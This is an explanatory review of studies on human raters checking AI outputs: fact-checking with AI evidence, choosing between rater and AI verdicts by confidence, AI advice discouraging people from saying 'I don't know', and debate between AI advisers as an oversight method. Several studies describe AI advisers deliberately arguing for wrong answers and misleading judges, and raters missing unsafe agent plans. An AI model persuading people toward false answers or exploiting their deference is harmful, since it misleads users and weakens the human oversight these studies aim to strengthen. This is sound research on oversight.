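*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of help on a task for which AI companies already use raters. Participants decided whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

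The fact-checker was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, and the majority verdict of unaided raters on 80.6 per cent. But it was much weaker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower. It was right on 60.5 per cent of these and the raters on 71.3 per cent. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy by

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

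to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

Separate groups of raters then judged the low-confidence sentences with nine kinds of help. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict scored 84 to 86 per cent when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score had the same drawback, even though the screen displayed a warning that the verdict might be wrong.

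Showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly raised accuracy on these sentences. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this help were 79.3 per cent accurate, compared with 71.3 per cent for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they were 64.0 per cent accurate, compared with 61.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Search results without the quotations made no clear difference, so the selection of evidence seems to have mattered.

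Combining the AI's confident verdicts with those of evidence-assisted raters gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 per cent. However, the assisted raters worked in a later round than the unaided ones, and the pool of raters was improving with practice. In a final round, unaided raters and the AI together reached 90.3 per cent. Evidence no longer helped these more practised raters, and the full explanation with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Part of the gain from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent may therefore have come from practice rather than from the evidence.

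### Opportunity and risk

Whether a rater can improve on an AI system depends on which items each gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 35,613 judgements by 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included factual questions, conversations in which a model might be lying, and plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as their verdict.

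They define two quantities:

- opportunity: the share of items on which the raters are right and the AI is wrong
- risk: the share of items on which the raters are wrong and the AI is right

Unaided raters were right on 62.5 per cent of items, and Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3 per cent. The opportunity, meaning the share of items that raters got right and Sonnet got wrong, was 12.7 per cent. An organiser who always knew which to believe would therefore have been right on 78.0 per cent of items. Sonnet shared more mistakes with Gemini than with people, so a second model would have been less useful than the raters.

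The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The raters saw them in random order and without the model's confidence, precautions meant to discourage deference. Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. But on items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. On items it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. These figures imply the following shares of all items:

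| | Unaided raters | Raters with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and Sonnet both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only the raters right (opportunity) | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right (risk) | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| Best possible accuracy | 78.0% | 72.4% |

The second kind of help split the task into smaller questions. Gemini answered the ones it was confident about, and raters could edit those answers and complete the rest. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but on items that Gemini got wrong it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Raters were meant to do the parts that were hard for Gemini, but on one dataset about cultural knowledge Gemini answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

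If every question had only two options, raters' accuracy on the items a model got wrong would equal their sensitivity to its errors, and their accuracy on the items it got right would equal their specificity. Many questions had more options, so the sum of the two accuracies is only a rough guide to how informative raters' verdicts were. With candidate answers, the sum fell from 1.13 to 1.04, close to the 1 expected from flagging at random. With the smaller questions, it fell only from 1.14 to 1.11. The smaller questions therefore mostly made raters more willing to accept Gemini's answers, whether right or wrong. The candidate answers had the same effect for Sonnet's answers, but they also made raters' verdicts less informative about whether Sonnet was right.

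When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16 per cent on a dataset about emotional conversations. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't deferring to it. They may have found the same answer convincing for the same reasons that Sonnet ranked it first.

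The effect of help also varied between tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a dataset about when to treat groups differently. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, where Sonnet had to suggest answers without searching the web. On detailed plans, raters became more accurate when the plan was safe, but their accuracy on unsafe plans fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and to 84.9 per cent with smaller questions. For a safety reviewer, that fall is more worrying than the average makes it look, because approving an unsafe plan can do more harm than rejecting a safe one.

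These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies with different raters, and their records don't show random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. But a less skilled group would probably do worse on all items, whereas the assisted raters did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as they would if they were deferring to it.

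### Choosing between a rater and an AI

To benefit, an organiser must choose whose verdict to use for each item without knowing who is right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and ways of adjusting those measures, with both assisted and unaided raters. On average, the chosen verdicts were 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

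This average counts only the best-performing selection rule in each set-up, so it makes the method look better than it is. But the comparison is also demanding, because without reference answers an organiser may not know whether the raters or the AI would do better on a new dataset. A rule that nearly matches the better of the two could therefore still be useful.

The main difficulty is that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73 per cent of the time and Gemini's 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement among the human raters is higher for the right one 64 per cent of the time. Better calibration doesn't necessarily help, because it can change the scores without changing how they rank the answers.

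Jain and colleagues had better conditions for selection, because they worked on a single task and their fact-checker's low confidence reliably identified sentences on which people did better. Even so, selection added only 1.6 points. Selecting by the AI's confidence also can't help with errors that the AI makes confidently, since those never go to a person.

Another approach is to have a language model read each question and predict whether a person or an AI would do better. Shi and colleagues gave the model rules based on patterns from an earlier study. Assigning questions this way did no better on average than using the AI for everything, so knowing where people did better on one set of tasks didn't help with another.

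### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Escalation often depends on raters admitting that a question is beyond them, and AI help may make them less willing to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, to see what people did with bad advice.

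In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the time without AI and 6 per cent of the time when they could ask it. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the rates were 44 and 3 per cent. In a later experiment the advice appeared automatically and the rate still fell, from 35 to 1 per cent, so the effect did not depend on people choosing to ask.

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, they were correct 9.2 per cent of the time, while people without the AI were correct 27.5 per cent of the time. Some must therefore have given up answers they would have got right without the AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

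Three of the experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They asked for advice slightly less often and were right more often when the AI was available, but they still rarely declined when they had it. In the experiment that reminded them of the payment before every question, they declined 8 per cent of the time with the AI and 41 per cent without it.

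Participants didn't know that the advice was usually wrong, and anyone used to accurate chatbots had some reason to trust this one. Delegating to it may therefore have been sensible, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that its advice was wrong too often for that. The experiments show that people don't recognise bad advice on questions they can't answer themselves, but they don't show that trusting AI is generally a mistake. Nobody has tested whether refusals fall as sharply when the advice is usually right.

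People may learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI model. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. When they got no feedback, the reliable model persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent. Raters who check work beyond their expertise seldom get such feedback.

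### Judging between opposing arguments

In debate, a second AI system argues against the first, which might expose errors that the rater would miss. Most experiments on debate compare it with a single adviser who argues for the right answer half of the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a rater who always believed the adviser would be right 50 per cent of the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged answers to questions about stories they hadn't read. Their advisers had read the stories and could reveal short quotations. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time when they heard two advisers debate and 74 per cent when they heard only one, and the debates were a third shorter. But when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate made no difference. The researchers suggested that the model might not yet be good enough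 at either deceiving or arguing.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with stronger AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent with a single AI adviser and 60 per cent with no adviser. Software marked the quotations that appeared in the story, so judges could be sure these were real without reading it.

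In both experiments the judges lacked information rather than skill. They were ordinary readers who could have answered most of the questions with the story and enough time. A good debate could make up for this by showing them the relevant sentence. It isn't clear that a debate could also help someone who has all the evidence but can't interpret it.

Some researchers from the first experiment later tried to test that harder case. They asked people with no programming experience to work out which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with AI models arguing for one or both. They abandoned the project after two pilots with five judges each. The models argued poorly for wrong answers on easy questions, and both sides made too many mistakes on hard ones. Judges did so well with a single adviser that the set-up couldn't represent an expert deceiving a novice. The researchers did not regard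 this as evidence against debate, but it left the question open.

Judges may also have opinions before they hear any argument. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Their accuracy on factual claims rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after they heard an AI debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after they heard a single AI adviser.

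The single adviser was often persuasive even when it was wrong. When it argued against a judge's correct opinion, the judge ended up with the wrong answer in 51 per cent of sessions. When it argued against an incorrect opinion, it convinced the judge in 75 per cent, so judges could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. Debate misled judges less often, at least those with mainstream views, who abandoned a correct answer in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with one adviser.

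*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, used judges who lacked expertise in the subject, rather than hiding a text from them. They watched Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the final score is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two statements. The judges in the debate group also started below 50 per cent, so even an uninformative debate that made them guess again would have improved their accuracy.

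In all four studies in which debate helped, judges were about 9 or 10 points more accurate after a debate than with one adviser. This is good evidence that an opponent limits the harm a misleading adviser can do, but it doesn't show that debate is better than relying on an AI system that usually gives the right answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using a method like debate did better than people who saw only a leading model's answer. In their preliminary experiment, people who read one argument for each side were right 73 per cent of the time, no better than the model's 75 per cent. In the fact-checking study, seeing an argument for each verdict neither helped raters when the AI's usual verdict was right nor hurt them when it was wrong.

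### When help informs and when it invites deference

AI help seems to inform raters when it gives them something they can check with what they already know. If a sentence claims that a bridge opened in 1912 and the AI finds a reliable page that gives the year as 1921, any careful reader can see the problem. The quotations that helped the fact-checkers and the readers of hidden stories worked in much the same way.

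Evidence is less useful when raters can't tell what it implies. The participants who researched evidence law could read about exceptions to the rule against hearsay, but they still had to judge whether an exception applied to their case. Many treated any fact that matched part of the AI's answer as support for all of it. Neither more reading nor a longer explanation from the same AI solves this problem.

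Recent work with AI judges suggests that a good objection can sometimes turn a hard judgement into an easy check. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had weaker models judge answers to coding and logic problems using criticisms from stronger models. One program was supposed to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The judge accepted the program until the critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes can't have a total of 3, because the minimum is 5. The judge checked this, found that the program handled that case incorrectly, and rejected the program.

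Critics helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of trusting them. In one of the other pairs, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection, citing a safeguard the program didn't contain. People might check objections more or less carefully than these models do. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some participants overlooked a defect even after running a test that exposed it.

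Raters who see only a verdict or a confidence score have much less to check, so they can only decide whether to trust it. Trusting it is often reasonable, but doing so doesn't help check the system. A rater who copies an AI system that is right on 95 of 100 answers will also be right on 95, but will catch none of its errors. A rater who rejects 3 of the 5 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones is right on only 88, but an expert who reviews those 13 rejections will see three of the system's errors. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing between kinds of AI help.

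Asking raters for their own opinion first may reduce deference, as Shi and colleagues suggest, but it is not enough. The participants who researched law and surgery gave an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, and still became more confident in its mistakes. A stricter approach is to keep the rater's original verdict, never show them the AI's, and send disagreements to experts. This preserves the rater's independence but creates a lot of work for the experts. In the study of safety tasks, only one of the two was right on 28 per cent of items, all of which would go to experts. Both were wrong on another 22 per cent, perhaps often with the same answer, in which case the mistake would not be escalated.
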